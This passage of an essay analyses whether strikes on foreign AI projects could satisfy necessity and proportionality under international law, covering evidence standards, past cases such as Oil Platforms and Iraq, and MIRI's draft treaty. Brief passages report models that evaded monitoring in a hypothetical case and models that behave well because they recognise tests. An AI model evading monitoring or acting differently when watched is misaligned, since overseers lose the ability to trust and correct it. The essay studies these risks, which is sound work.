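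That is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that bombing is one of them. The surveys estimate how likely disaster is, but not how much an attack on a particular building would reduce that likelihood. A strike may reduce a large risk only very slightly. Druzin and colleagues make a precautionary argument for regulation, which is a sensible response to a danger of unknown size because governments can relax it later and companies can restart suspended training runs. The precautionary principle also applies to a strike, because the deaths it causes can't be reversed and it could start an irreversible war, the probability of which is also unknown.

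Blum and Luban object more generally that a true calculation of this kind needs a probability and a value for every possible outcome of every option, which nobody can produce. They think moral principles for war should be usable by people with limited time and information. A leader with six weeks to decide cannot fill in the formula, but can still use it in reverse, by working out how much the strike would have to reduce the risk and asking whether anyone has a good reason to believe it would reduce the risk by that much.

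### Rivals with the same claim

If two great powers each had a superintelligence project, each might trust its own engineers and believe that destroying the other's project would lower the risk of extinction by two percentage points. Using the numbers in the worked example, each strike would prevent 160 million expected deaths and cause 20 million, so both would pass the proportionality test. Each government could then justify attacking first, and would want to do so before the other did. This is a strange result because the law of self-defense does not allow a state to use force against an attack that is lawful self-defense.

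McMahan raised the same difficulty about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening the United States. Critics replied that much the same was true of the United States, yet no American official would have agreed that Iraq could attack first. McMahan concludes that anyone who defends preventive war must state conditions they could accept when other countries apply them.

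A defender might limit the right to states facing an unjust threat. McMahan agrees with the limit but doubts it would restrain anyone, because the citizens of most countries believe the threats they face are unjust and those they pose are not. In the AI race, each government is likely to think its own superintelligence would be safe and benevolent.

Americans have a practical reason to take this seriously, because a rule that let the United States bomb a Chinese project on these grounds would also let China bomb an American one. At present, China has more reason to fear being left behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could keep rivals from starting a preventive war out of fear that America was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. It proposes reassuring them that America would not use such an advantage to trample them.

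Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the threat is mutual and deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. The mutual threat is useful for deterrence as long as neither side acts. A legal right to strike, however, would allow each government to act as soon as its own estimate of the danger is high enough.

One way to reduce the symmetry is to judge the general rule instead of the single strike, and to narrow the rule until one could accept everyone using it. In the Russian version of his 2004 article on preventive war, Luban (2016) excludes threats to a state's economic interest in a higher standard of living and threats whose gravity is unrelated to the deliberate acts of the state that would be attacked. Otherwise, he argues, the doctrine would justify too many wars. The second exclusion rules out a strike in Case C, where the fear is of an accident, but not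 in Case A, where officials have discussed an attack. Case B is harder to classify because the great power is deliberately building the system, but nobody there intends to lose control of it.

A state's conduct can also set it apart from its rival. If the threatened state in Case B had stopped its own project and opened its data centers to inspectors, it could make a claim that the great power could not simply make in return.

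### The benefits of AI

The formula includes the people a superintelligence might kill but not those it might save. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) mentions possible breakthroughs in science, medicine and economic productivity. If a strike delays a cure for cancer, people will die whom the cure would have saved.

The loss could be large, but it may not change the result. About 60 million people die each year. If there is an even chance that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a strike that delays it by seven months would lead to about 1.75 million more expected deaths. That raises the break-even point in the worked example from 0.25 points to 0.27. If superintelligence were certain to prevent half of all deaths, the same delay would lead to 17.5 million more deaths and raise the break-even point to about 0.47. These benefits would matter more in Case A, where the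 other expected deaths from the strike are few, although a secret system for attacking another country's power grid is unlikely to lead to medical advances.

It isn't clear that the law would count such losses, even though the balance-of-harm test includes economic damage. A factory's current output is much easier to measure than the discoveries of a machine that does not exist. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) describes a consequentialist interpretation that counts all of a war's benefits towards its proportionality. Many just war theorists reject that, because a government could then use an economic boom to help justify a war. They are usually more willing to count every kind of harm. On their approach, the threatened state would have to count the medicines its strike delays, but could not count the money its own AI companies would make from a competitor's destruction.

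What superintelligence would do for people in general differs from what it would do for the government that built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses game theory to study when states would prefer a moratorium, and finds that they may prefer one when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The prospect of supremacy helps predict what governments will do, but its loss should not count against a strike, since the host state has no right to dominate other countries.

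### Killing people who did not create the risk

A strike that passes the calculation may still wrong the people it kills. In Case A, the cook and the night guard did not decide to build the system and may not know what it is for. Under a calculation of expected deaths, saving enough other people can justify killing them.

McMahan thinks a person is liable to attack only if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat, or for some other wrong that could justify war. Planning an attack can be enough. The officials in Case A who discussed shutting down the power grid may therefore be liable, and perhaps also the engineers who knew of the plan and worked on it. But the officials are unlikely to be in the converted factory when it is bombed. McMahan sees this as a general problem with preventive war, because the people attacked are mainly ordinary soldiers who may know nothing of their leaders'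 plans. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, he writes that he knows of nobody who has argued that people agree to be targets of this kind merely by becoming soldiers, and someone who takes a job at an AI company has agreed to even less.

Another of McMahan's examples is more useful for Case C. Doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99 percent likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life, though he has committed no crime. But this would be an injustice to him, and society would owe him compensation, perhaps including great efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible. The company in Case C has also attacked nobody, though its tests suggest that its model could become dangerous. Suspending the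 training run is equivalent to keeping the boy apart, and would be much easier to justify than bombing the campus.

McMahan thinks a state may override the ban on killing innocent people if failing to act would be disastrous from an impartial point of view. Human extinction would certainly qualify, so defenders of strikes could appeal to this exception. They would still need good evidence that disaster is likely and that the strike would help, and McMahan thinks governments can rarely meet this burden.

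His favorable view of the Osirak raid shows how much the innocent matter to him. He thought there was a very strong case that the raid was legitimate, partly because he believed that Israel had destroyed the reactor without causing casualties. The raid in fact killed eleven people. The case for it may still hold, but it can no longer rest on the absence of casualties, which he considered important.

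Defenders of strikes can reply that extinction would also kill the host state's population, so the strike protects them too. They could add that many of those people may not want the project. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But wanting a project to stop does not mean agreeing to die in an attack on it. The argument that the strike protects them also fails when the attacker fears domination rather than extinction, since the people of the host state would not expect their own government to subjugate them.

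One could build the objection into the calculation by giving more weight to deaths the strike causes than to deaths it prevents. In *Just Strike*, Huntsman, a US Air Force major, adapts the philosopher Seth Lazar's "rights-based expected utility approach" for commanders deciding on a preemptive attack under uncertainty. Under this approach, a commander should consider the chance of violating someone's rights as well as the number of lives at stake. Suppose each death from the strike counts ten times. Counting the 200 people killed directly in Case B this way makes almost no difference, because it adds only 1,800 to the total. If deaths in the resulting war also count ten times, the strike has to reduce the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.25. The result therefore depends largely on whether a government that risks a nuclear war is responsible for the war's victims in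 anything like the way it is responsible for the people it bombs.

Compensation would at least make the attacker bear some of the loss. McMahan's argument implies that a state owes it to innocent victims even when the strike was justified. Stahn (2025), in *Save in the Common Interest*, instead proposes it for cases where a state has violated necessity or proportionality. He also warns that governments can use these two limits to rationalize the harm war does to people. A formula that counts billions of lives on one side could make that easier.

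### Threats to a state's survival

In 1996 the Court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. A threatened state might argue that this uncertainty frees it from weighing harms at all. The argument has some appeal, since Greenwood's point about small countries that resist a hopeless invasion shows that a state may defend things that can't be measured in deaths. The value of independence is especially hard to measure this way when the fear is that a rival's superintelligence will subjugate people without killing them.

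But a 1 percent chance of disaster, as estimated by analysts, does not put a state's survival at stake in the same way as an army approaching the capital. If any chance of destruction were enough, every nuclear-armed state would always be in an extreme circumstance of self-defense, because its rivals could destroy it at any time. The argument also works only if the strike makes the state safer. In Case B, a nuclear war could destroy the threatened state within hours, so its own survival is a reason for restraint as well as for action. The host state's survival would also be at stake in that war, and the Court gave no reason to value it less.

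### Possible limits

A minimum probability would prevent the smallest risks from justifying a strike. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf wanted "very good moral certainty" that an adversary intended harm, as Blum and Luban note. A modern rule might require at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Any such minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, and a government that believed the chance was 9 percent would be tempted to round up. The result would also depend on how the government grouped the threats. Five independent projects that each carried a 3 percent risk would all fall below the minimum, but their combined risk would be about 14 percent.

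The law's imminence requirement may already set a rough minimum probability of harm. McMahan suggests that an actual or imminent attack matters largely as evidence that harm is very likely. If so, a government that could show an attack was imminent would seldom be acting on a tiny probability. Weakening the requirement to allow earlier strikes would remove that protection and make a separate minimum probability more important.

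Blum and Luban offer a limit that does not depend on one number. They argue that no state is entitled to zero risk, because a state usually reduces its own risk by shifting danger to foreigners. They set the limit by asking people to imagine not knowing where in the world they will live, and to consider what danger would make everyday life unbearable. In their view, once a state has reduced its risk to a bearable level, it may not endanger innocent outsiders to reduce it further. They developed this idea to decide when a war must end, with bombs in cafés and drones overhead in mind, and it suits AI less well. Many people now believe there is a real chance of extinction and still go to work each morning, so the danger is bearable in that sense, but it would be odd to conclude that they must accept it.

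Blum and Luban's consistency test is easier to use. If a state demands much stricter protection from foreign enemies than from other dangers of the same size, they take it as a sign that the state is judging risks irrationally. A government that would bomb a foreign data center to reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point should be willing to impose a costly law on its own AI companies for the same reduction. If it is unwilling, it is probably more concerned about the foreign rival than about extinction.

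Scher and colleagues favor "narrowly targeted airstrikes" as a last resort and say that the force should stop once the threat is gone. Such a cap on force limits how many people the strike itself kills, but in Case B those deaths are a tiny part of the expected harm. Nearly all of it comes from the other side's response, which the attacker cannot cap. A government could instead promise not to launch any strike with more than, say, one chance in a thousand of starting a nuclear war. That would rule out Case B and might still allow Case A. It would also mean that only countries without nuclear weapons could be bombed, which would give them a reason to acquire some. Stahn criticizes recent extensions of self-defense for letting a few powerful states use force to advance their interests, and this rule would be open to the same criticism.

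The strictest proposal would require a strike to be nearly certain to succeed. This would prevent governments from killing people for a plan that probably will not work, and it would focus attention on the reduction in risk, which the weighing depends on. But the requirement is too strict. A strike that halved a 40 percent chance of extinction would avert 1.6 billion expected deaths, yet it would not qualify because half the danger would remain. Wilmshurst says that a state attacking a private group abroad must show that force will meet the danger, but just war theory traditionally requires only a reasonable chance of success.

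A better rule might require the expected benefit to be several times the expected harm, to allow for errors and for the wrong done to innocent people. If the required ratio were four to one, the strike in Case B would have to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the risk were 10 percent and the next developer's system were just as dangerous, the seven-month delay would have to create a one-in-ten chance of a lasting halt, which the great power whose data centers had just been bombed would have to agree to.

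The strike in Case A could meet the same margin even if the risk of extinction were ignored. Suppose an attack on the threatened state's power grid and air defenses would kill 50,000 people, and destroying the chips would cut the chance of such an attack from 30 percent to 10 percent. The strike would avert 10,000 expected deaths, more than nine times the 1,050 it was expected to cause. The threatened state would do better to base its argument on the attack its enemies have discussed than on the risk of extinction.

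## Evidence, mistakes and who judges

The calculation for Case A assumes that the threatened state has read its evidence correctly. If the defector lied or an analyst misjudged a satellite image, the strike would kill the staff of the converted factory without averting any threat. A government therefore has to know how sure it must be before it attacks, and who will decide afterwards whether it was sure enough.

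### The standard of judgment

The "strict and objective" standard that the International Court of Justice set in *Oil Platforms*, read literally, makes a strike unlawful if it was not in fact necessary, however careful the government had been. Bethlehem wanted the Court to allow some latitude, but he still set a high threshold for evidence. He would have shifted the test for a threatened catastrophe from imminence towards what a state can reasonably foresee. A government that fears superintelligence would find more support in that approach than in anything in the Court's judgments.

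Berman worried about letting governments judge their own cases. He argued that if a sincere belief in danger were enough, the law could not protect a peaceful country from a lawless neighbor. But he too accepted that a state needs a reasonable margin in difficult circumstances.

Wilmshurst takes a middle position. A state may use force only "on a proper factual basis" and after assessing the facts in good faith. She recognizes that the state can rely only on the facts available at the time, but she requires grounds that others can assess objectively. One can reconcile this with *Oil Platforms* by asking what a reasonable government would have concluded from the same information. Greenwood's answer to her questionnaire offers a useful version of that test, which requires enough real evidence to convince a detached bystander and not just someone who wants to be convinced. This matters for strikes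 on AI projects because a government that is losing an AI race may well want the evidence to justify a strike.

The state that used force has to prove its case, but lawyers disagree about how strong the proof must be. Stahn cites Judge Krylov, who wrote in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a court should not condemn a state on the basis of probabilities. The principles that Bethlehem published in 2012 on attacks by armed groups require only a "reasonable and objective basis" for a government's conclusions. The United States, Britain and Australia have adopted that standard, which Stahn considers low and easy to manipulate.

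Wilmshurst places a heavier burden of proof on a state the more far-reaching and irreversible its action is. Cutting a power line that engineers can repair within days would need less proof than bombing the factory in Case A, and bombing fourteen data centers in a nuclear-armed country would need much more. Supporters of strikes could answer that weak evidence should be enough because extinction is irreversible too. But Wilmshurst ties the burden of proof to the state's own action, though she lets the gravity of a threat count when a state judges imminence.

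She also wants the evidence made public where reasonable, except for material that would expose a source or that consists of many small pieces only an analyst could interpret. In Case A, the threatened state could publish its shipping records and probably its satellite images. Publishing the intercepted messages might reveal how it obtained them, so it could show them privately to members of the Security Council instead. According to Stahn, the United States, Britain and France have disputed any formal duty to disclose evidence. Lowe thought a state could keep its evidence secret if it accepted the consequences of leaving its action unjustified.

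*Oil Platforms* shows how demanding a court can be about evidence. The United States offered satellite images to prove that Iran had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, but the Court found them too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen a missile pass overhead, but he had not seen its launch or impact. He gave his statement ten years later, and only the English version recorded the missile's direction. The Court also refused to infer Iran's responsibility from a threat its president had made three months earlier. It gave little weight to shipping organizations that blamed Iran, because many reports of a fact may come from one source. Mines found near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

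The threatened state in Case A has some of the same kinds of evidence. Its intercepted messages are better evidence than a public threat, because officials have less reason to bluff in private. But if its analysts searched the shipping records and satellite images only after hearing the defector's story, and interpreted them in light of it, those sources are less independent of the story than they look.

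### What a government would have to prove about an AI project

According to *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026), a state acting before an attack must show that the threat is real, serious and too close for alternatives to work. For an AI project, the government would have to establish what the developers are training, how capable the model will be, whether anyone will be able to control it, and how this would lead to an attack or comparable harm. If analysts are 80 percent sure of each point, given that the earlier ones are true, they should be only about 41 percent sure of all four.

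The physical site is the easiest part to assess. Waste heat and electricity use give a rough idea of how many chips are running, but they don't show whether the chips are training one powerful model, training many small ones or forecasting the weather. In Case A, only the defector and the intercepted messages connect the building to a weapon.

It is harder to predict what a model will be able to do when training ends. Developers can forecast some measures well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, based on trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But no one can tell from such a score whether a model can break into a power grid, and a foreign government would need to know the developer's data and methods to make even this forecast.

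Finished models are hard to measure too. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours about half the time. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's test tasks. A government watching a factory by satellite cannot be very precise when specialists with direct access to a model are this uncertain.

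Control is even harder to test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model might therefore behave well only because it recognizes a test, so good results would not fully reassure a frightened government. Bad results are also ambiguous. In Case C, earlier versions of the model evaded monitoring. This is a good reason to suspend the final training run, but it does not show that the final model would escape and kill people abroad.

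Experts disagree on how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction.

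These estimates give a government good reason to worry, but they can't support fine calculations. In the worked example for Case B, the strike's benefits would equal its harms if it cut the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody can detect a change that small when respected estimates of the whole risk differ by several points or more.

Forecasters' track records on AI do not settle the disagreement about extinction risk. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked early results from its 2022 tournament and found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about extinction. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, to AI achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did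 that July. These results are a reason to take predictions of rapid progress seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether the resulting systems will be deadly.

Forecasters have also predicted advances too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021. Timing errors matter even when the forecast eventually comes true, because a government that wrongly expects a dangerous model in six weeks may abandon negotiations and strike when it still had a year to negotiate.

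Intentions may be the hardest thing to prove. A Lawfare post about possible strikes on Iran stressed how difficult it is to find out what the Supreme Leader has decided about nuclear weapons. In Case B, the great power's leaders may not yet have decided what they would do with a superintelligence, in which case even a well-placed spy would have no decision to report.

Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, argues that rules of evidence reflect choices about which risks to run. Some states will wait too long under a legal standard of near-certainty, while some will bomb harmless buildings if suspicion is enough. Waxman expects that in the hardest weapons crises, the intelligence will remain open to reasonable debate that can't be resolved with a high level of certainty.

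A government might ask its own AI systems to assess the evidence. Roscini thinks that they may help identify incoming attacks, but that necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate easily into code. Predictive systems also rely on patterns in past data, and there is no data on past superintelligences.

### Whether anyone can judge a threat that never arrived

Even perfect evidence about a project's present state would leave its future unknown. Wilmshurst calls this the "fatal flaw" of preventive force, because nobody can judge afterwards whether it was lawful to use force to stop a threat that did not yet exist.

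A government considering a strike on an AI project has little reason to be careful, because nobody could later prove it wrong. If no catastrophe follows, the attacker can say that the strike worked, and its critics can say that there was never any danger. If another developer builds a superintelligence two years later and it proves harmless, the attacker can say that the one it prevented would have been different.

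The best reply is that investigators can still find out what was there. They could learn the size of the training run from logs, and they might learn from internal messages what officials planned to do with the model. Outsiders could test saved copies of the model. Weapons programs have left such traces before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear program much larger than foreign governments had realized. Most people would accept that the threat in Case A was real if investigators found orders to attack the threatened state's power grid on a particular date, but that state could not justify its strike if they found a translation system.

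This reply works better for a planned attack than for an accident, because a plan exists before anyone carries it out and records can prove it. In Case C, the fear is that a model the company has not finished would escape its control. Investigators could test the latest copy, but they might have to complete the training to learn what the finished model would do, and nobody who believed the danger was real should attempt that.

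A strike may also destroy evidence that investigators need. In *Oil Platforms*, American forces did not board the platforms that held the control centers at Salman and Nasr, and the Court noted that the United States offered no evidence of military activity at those two complexes. American forces seized documents at Reshadat, but Iran said the Americans had mistranslated them and taken them out of context, and the Court did not find the American evidence convincing. A government that plans to justify a strike later should therefore prefer methods that leave records intact, such as destroying the factory's transformer in Case A, and ask neutral inspectors to collect those records. In Case B, no inspector could enter without the great power's permission.

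Records found afterwards also cannot turn a reckless guess into a good-faith assessment. If the threatened state in Case A had bombed the factory on a rumor and then discovered real attack plans, it would have been right only by luck. Other governments might forgive it, but by Wilmshurst's standard it would still have acted without a proper factual basis.

### Honest mistakes

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that governments can be confident and wrong about another state's weapons. American and British leaders said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the country had no stockpiles of such weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Philippe Sands noted in his evidence to Parliament that Britain did not justify the war as self-defense,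 but its intelligence failures are just as relevant to states that use that justification.

Case A closely resembles Iraq. Much of the evidence for Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories came from one engineer, code-named Curveball, who had fled to Germany and later admitted that he made the story up. Iraq's long history of obstructing inspectors also made it look guilty. The host government's refusal to allow inspections in Case A is a reason for suspicion, but a government may also refuse because it is hiding smuggled chips or does not want its enemies to see how weak it is.

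The inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March they had found no such weapons. Their head, Hans Blix, said they needed months to finish, but the invasion began first. A British inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

Wilmshurst wants governments to have proper internal procedures for assessing intelligence, and Sands thought that Iraq had damaged public trust in Britain's procedures. One useful procedure would be to give a separate team all the evidence and have it argue that the AI project is harmless. Adam Roberts, another participant, thought other countries might also need to test the evidence. He disliked Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" because it discourages careful thought.

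A government could do all this and still be wrong. The law could excuse any honest mistake or only one that was also reasonable, as *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) explains, or it could hold the state responsible however careful it had been. The article concerns the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, killing 176 people, after its air defenses reportedly mistook the plane for a missile.

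Past cases do not settle whether a strike made by mistake is unlawful. In 1904, a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found that the attack was not justified, and Russia paid compensation. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, believing it was a fighter. The United States said it had acted in self-defense, and later paid the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility. Several governments seemed willing to accept that such a mistake might not be unlawful.

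Milanovic has tentatively suggested excusing honest and reasonable mistakes when a state has to react without time to deliberate. This makes sense for a captain with minutes to identify an aircraft, but not for a strike on an AI project, which a government would plan over weeks and could usually postpone while it checked its sources. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is more generous. It would judge a state by whether it reasonably concluded, from the information it had at the time, that an armed attack was about to occur, even if that conclusion later proved wrong.

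The American missile attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in August 1998 is closer to Case A. The United States said the factory was linked to chemical weapons and to the group that had just bombed two American embassies. James Gow, who answered Wilmshurst's questionnaire, understood that the information later proved out of date and wrong. He thought a state might have to act on what it could reasonably know, but must take responsibility afterwards. For a strike on an AI project, that responsibility should include compensation even if the mistake was reasonable, since having to pay gives a government another reason to check its information first.

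Excusing mistakes would do little for people killed because of a bad forecast. If the factory in Case A turned out to contain no AI chips, everyone could see the error, but if the analysts were right about its contents and wrong only in predicting that the model would become dangerous, nobody could prove their mistake.

### Who judges in practice

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to send the Security Council the report required by Article 51 may suggest that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defense. But reports are easy to send, and Stahn finds that states tend to send rather generic letters. He wants them to include the evidence and explain how they have met the limits of necessity and proportionality. For an AI project, a useful letter would identify the site, describe the expected attack and list the alternatives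 the government had tried.

The Council seldom gives a clear verdict. It condemned Israel over Osirak, but after the attack in Sudan it did not act on Sudan's request for a mission to examine the ruins. In 2015 it called on states to fight the Islamic State group in Syria without mentioning Article 51, and Stahn notes that both supporters and critics of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine could claim that the resolution left their position intact. In Case B, the great power could veto any resolution that approved the strike, and the attacker, if it were also a permanent member, could veto any resolution that condemned it.

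Other governments therefore do most of the judging, through public statements, sanctions and decisions about whether to help. They often have little evidence, and many stay silent for political reasons. In 2018, the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States complained about after-the-fact claims of self-defense against terrorism and called for a more open debate. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto. Stahn proposes a similar procedure for self-defense, under which a state would have to explain its use of force to the Assembly if the Council was blocked. The Assembly could not compel the state to release its intelligence, but a refusal would be public.

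Courts rarely get to judge whether a strike was lawful self-defense. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, Iran sued in November 1992, and the International Court of Justice ruled in November 2003 (*Case concerning Oil Platforms*, 2003). The Court could hear that case only because of a 1955 treaty between the two countries, which the United States has since ended. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, with exceptions. In Case B, the Court probably could not hear a claim about the strike unless both governments agreed.

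## How a draft treaty on superintelligence words the two limits

States could settle some of these disputes in advance by agreeing which AI projects to forbid, who may inspect them and who reviews an attack on one. The most detailed attempt is the draft agreement that MIRI's staff published in November 2025. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared that September on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters, who are AI researchers, describe themselves on that site as "not well-versed in international law". The November text seems to be the latest. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates it, and the version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 leaves out the articles.

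### When a party may act

Article XII, on Protective Actions, relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and allows "pre-emptive actions". A party may act on "credible evidence" that any state or group is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to.

Existing law requires an attack to be imminent. The draft treaty's test is much looser, since only the development work has to be imminent. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), anticipatory self-defense requires a state to be virtually certain that an attack will happen, and when, where and by whom. A government could have excellent evidence of a forbidden training run without knowing any of these things.

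Under the draft, if developers exceed the agreed training limits without permission, the other parties assume that they are trying to build superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The threatened state would not have to show that the project could produce such an AI. The main limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform during training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many. The other parties would therefore assume that a company training a similar model without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

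### Necessity and proportionality in Article XII

The draft treaty requires a Protective Action to be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". This wording fits the amount-of-force test because it measures force against what is needed to stop the work. No clause bars an action whose total damage would be excessive in relation to the harm avoided. The drafters probably saw little need for one, since they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. But a state that relies on Article 51 must also satisfy any balance-of-harm test in general law.

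The draft requires parties to limit harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law is stricter because it requires all feasible precautions and forbids excessive civilian harm regardless of mission requirements. If the threatened state in Case A could stop the training run only by destroying the power station that supplies the town's hospital, the strike might comply with the draft but violate humanitarian law.

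The draft's last-resort rule is also weaker than it looks. Protective Actions "should" be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but the rule only requires a party to try something else first. A party could impose visa bans and bomb a few days later, without considering whether sanctions would have worked within months. MIRI describes force as available in emergencies or "after exhausting the alternatives", which is closer to general law than the draft itself is.

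The rule that other measures come first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". General law also lets a state skip an alternative that would take too long, but the state has to show this for each alternative. Almost any race to superintelligence is time-sensitive, so the exception could easily apply in most cases. The September version of *Article XII* used "shall", the usual treaty word for a binding duty, to require that other measures come first. The November version dropped "shall" from the whole article, perhaps only for style.

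### Safeguards against abuse

The remaining clauses of Article XII are mostly stricter than general law:

| Clause | Existing law | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No annexation or permanent occupation, and no use of the action as a pretext for regime change or wider military aims | Annexation is unlawful, but self-defense may in rare cases require removing a government | Stricter on regime change |
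| A public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, "as soon as security permits" | An immediate report to the Security Council | Stricter on content, looser on timing, silent on evidence |
| A duty to stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, the host verifiably gives up its chips, or the attacker decides the threat has abated | A duty to stop once the state has ended or averted the attack | Stricter, because the host knows how to end the attack |
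| No reprisals or sanctions by other parties against a "measured" action | States may sanction an attacker and help the victim of an unlawful attack defend itself | Looser |

Requiring a public statement would rule out the anonymous sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja accept as part of MAIM. But the attacker would not have to publish its evidence or list the alternatives it had tried, though Stahn wants reports to the Security Council to include both.

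Article V could reduce the harm from a strike. Parties would declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would try not to house AI chips with other computers. MIRI's drafters want this separation because it makes inspection easier, but it would also keep hospital records out of the buildings most likely to be attacked. They chose not to require the remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues favor, partly because they think states could probably shut data centers down without much collateral damage. Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings are a reason to doubt that, because they permanently destroyed some customers' data.

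### Inspections and review

Articles X and XI would do the most to clarify necessity, because they set deadlines for steps that general law leaves vague. When one party notifies another that it suspects a violation, the accused party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If that fails, the suspicious party can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

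The council is the weak point because it decides by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own data centers or an ally's. The drafters modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its own council vote to stop it.

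Article XII allows any single party to take Protective Action, including bombing a building, on its own judgment, although sending inspectors into that building requires the approval of two great powers. The drafters hope the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but no clause obliges them to.

The council would also review each Protective Action to decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. This is an improvement in principle, because the Security Council has no duty to decide this. But the council could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without that country's consent. It could condemn a strike by a smaller country whenever those two countries agreed, so the limits would constrain weak states much more than strong ones.

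The September version did not have this problem. Its council had 15 members, including the Security Council's five permanent ones, and decided by majority vote. It also had to report each action to a conference of all the parties. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council, saying it reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and is more flexible. They may be right that neither great power would join if others could outvote it.

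A smaller change would bar council members from voting on their own attacks. The parties could also let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about Protective Actions, just as the 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States let it hear the dispute over the oil platforms. The draft has no such clause and does not mention compensation for victims of an unjustified strike.

### What parties can consent to in advance

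A foreign operation does not violate the ban on force if the host state validly consents to it. By joining the treaty, states could consent in advance to inspections and to the seizure of undeclared chips. Article VII also mentions devices that would let the council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. Remote shutoff is probably the best use of advance consent, because the host would have accepted a specific measure that requires no bombing.

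Consent to an airstrike is more doubtful, since the host government would almost certainly object by the time the aircraft arrived. Lawyers disagree about whether an earlier treaty can override that objection, and past cases offer little support for the view that it can. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to "take action" to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. The African Union's founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 one of the Union's councils authorized 5,000 troops for Burundi, whose government threatened to treat them as invaders. A month later, African leaders decided not to send the troops without Burundi's consent.

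Even valid consent covers only what the state agreed to. A party to the draft would have accepted necessary and proportionate action, so an unnecessary or disproportionate strike would fall outside its consent.

Consent obtained by threats is also a problem. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, describes a hypothetical alliance of great powers that makes clear it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force. A small country that signed to save its data centers from bombing might therefore not have given valid consent.

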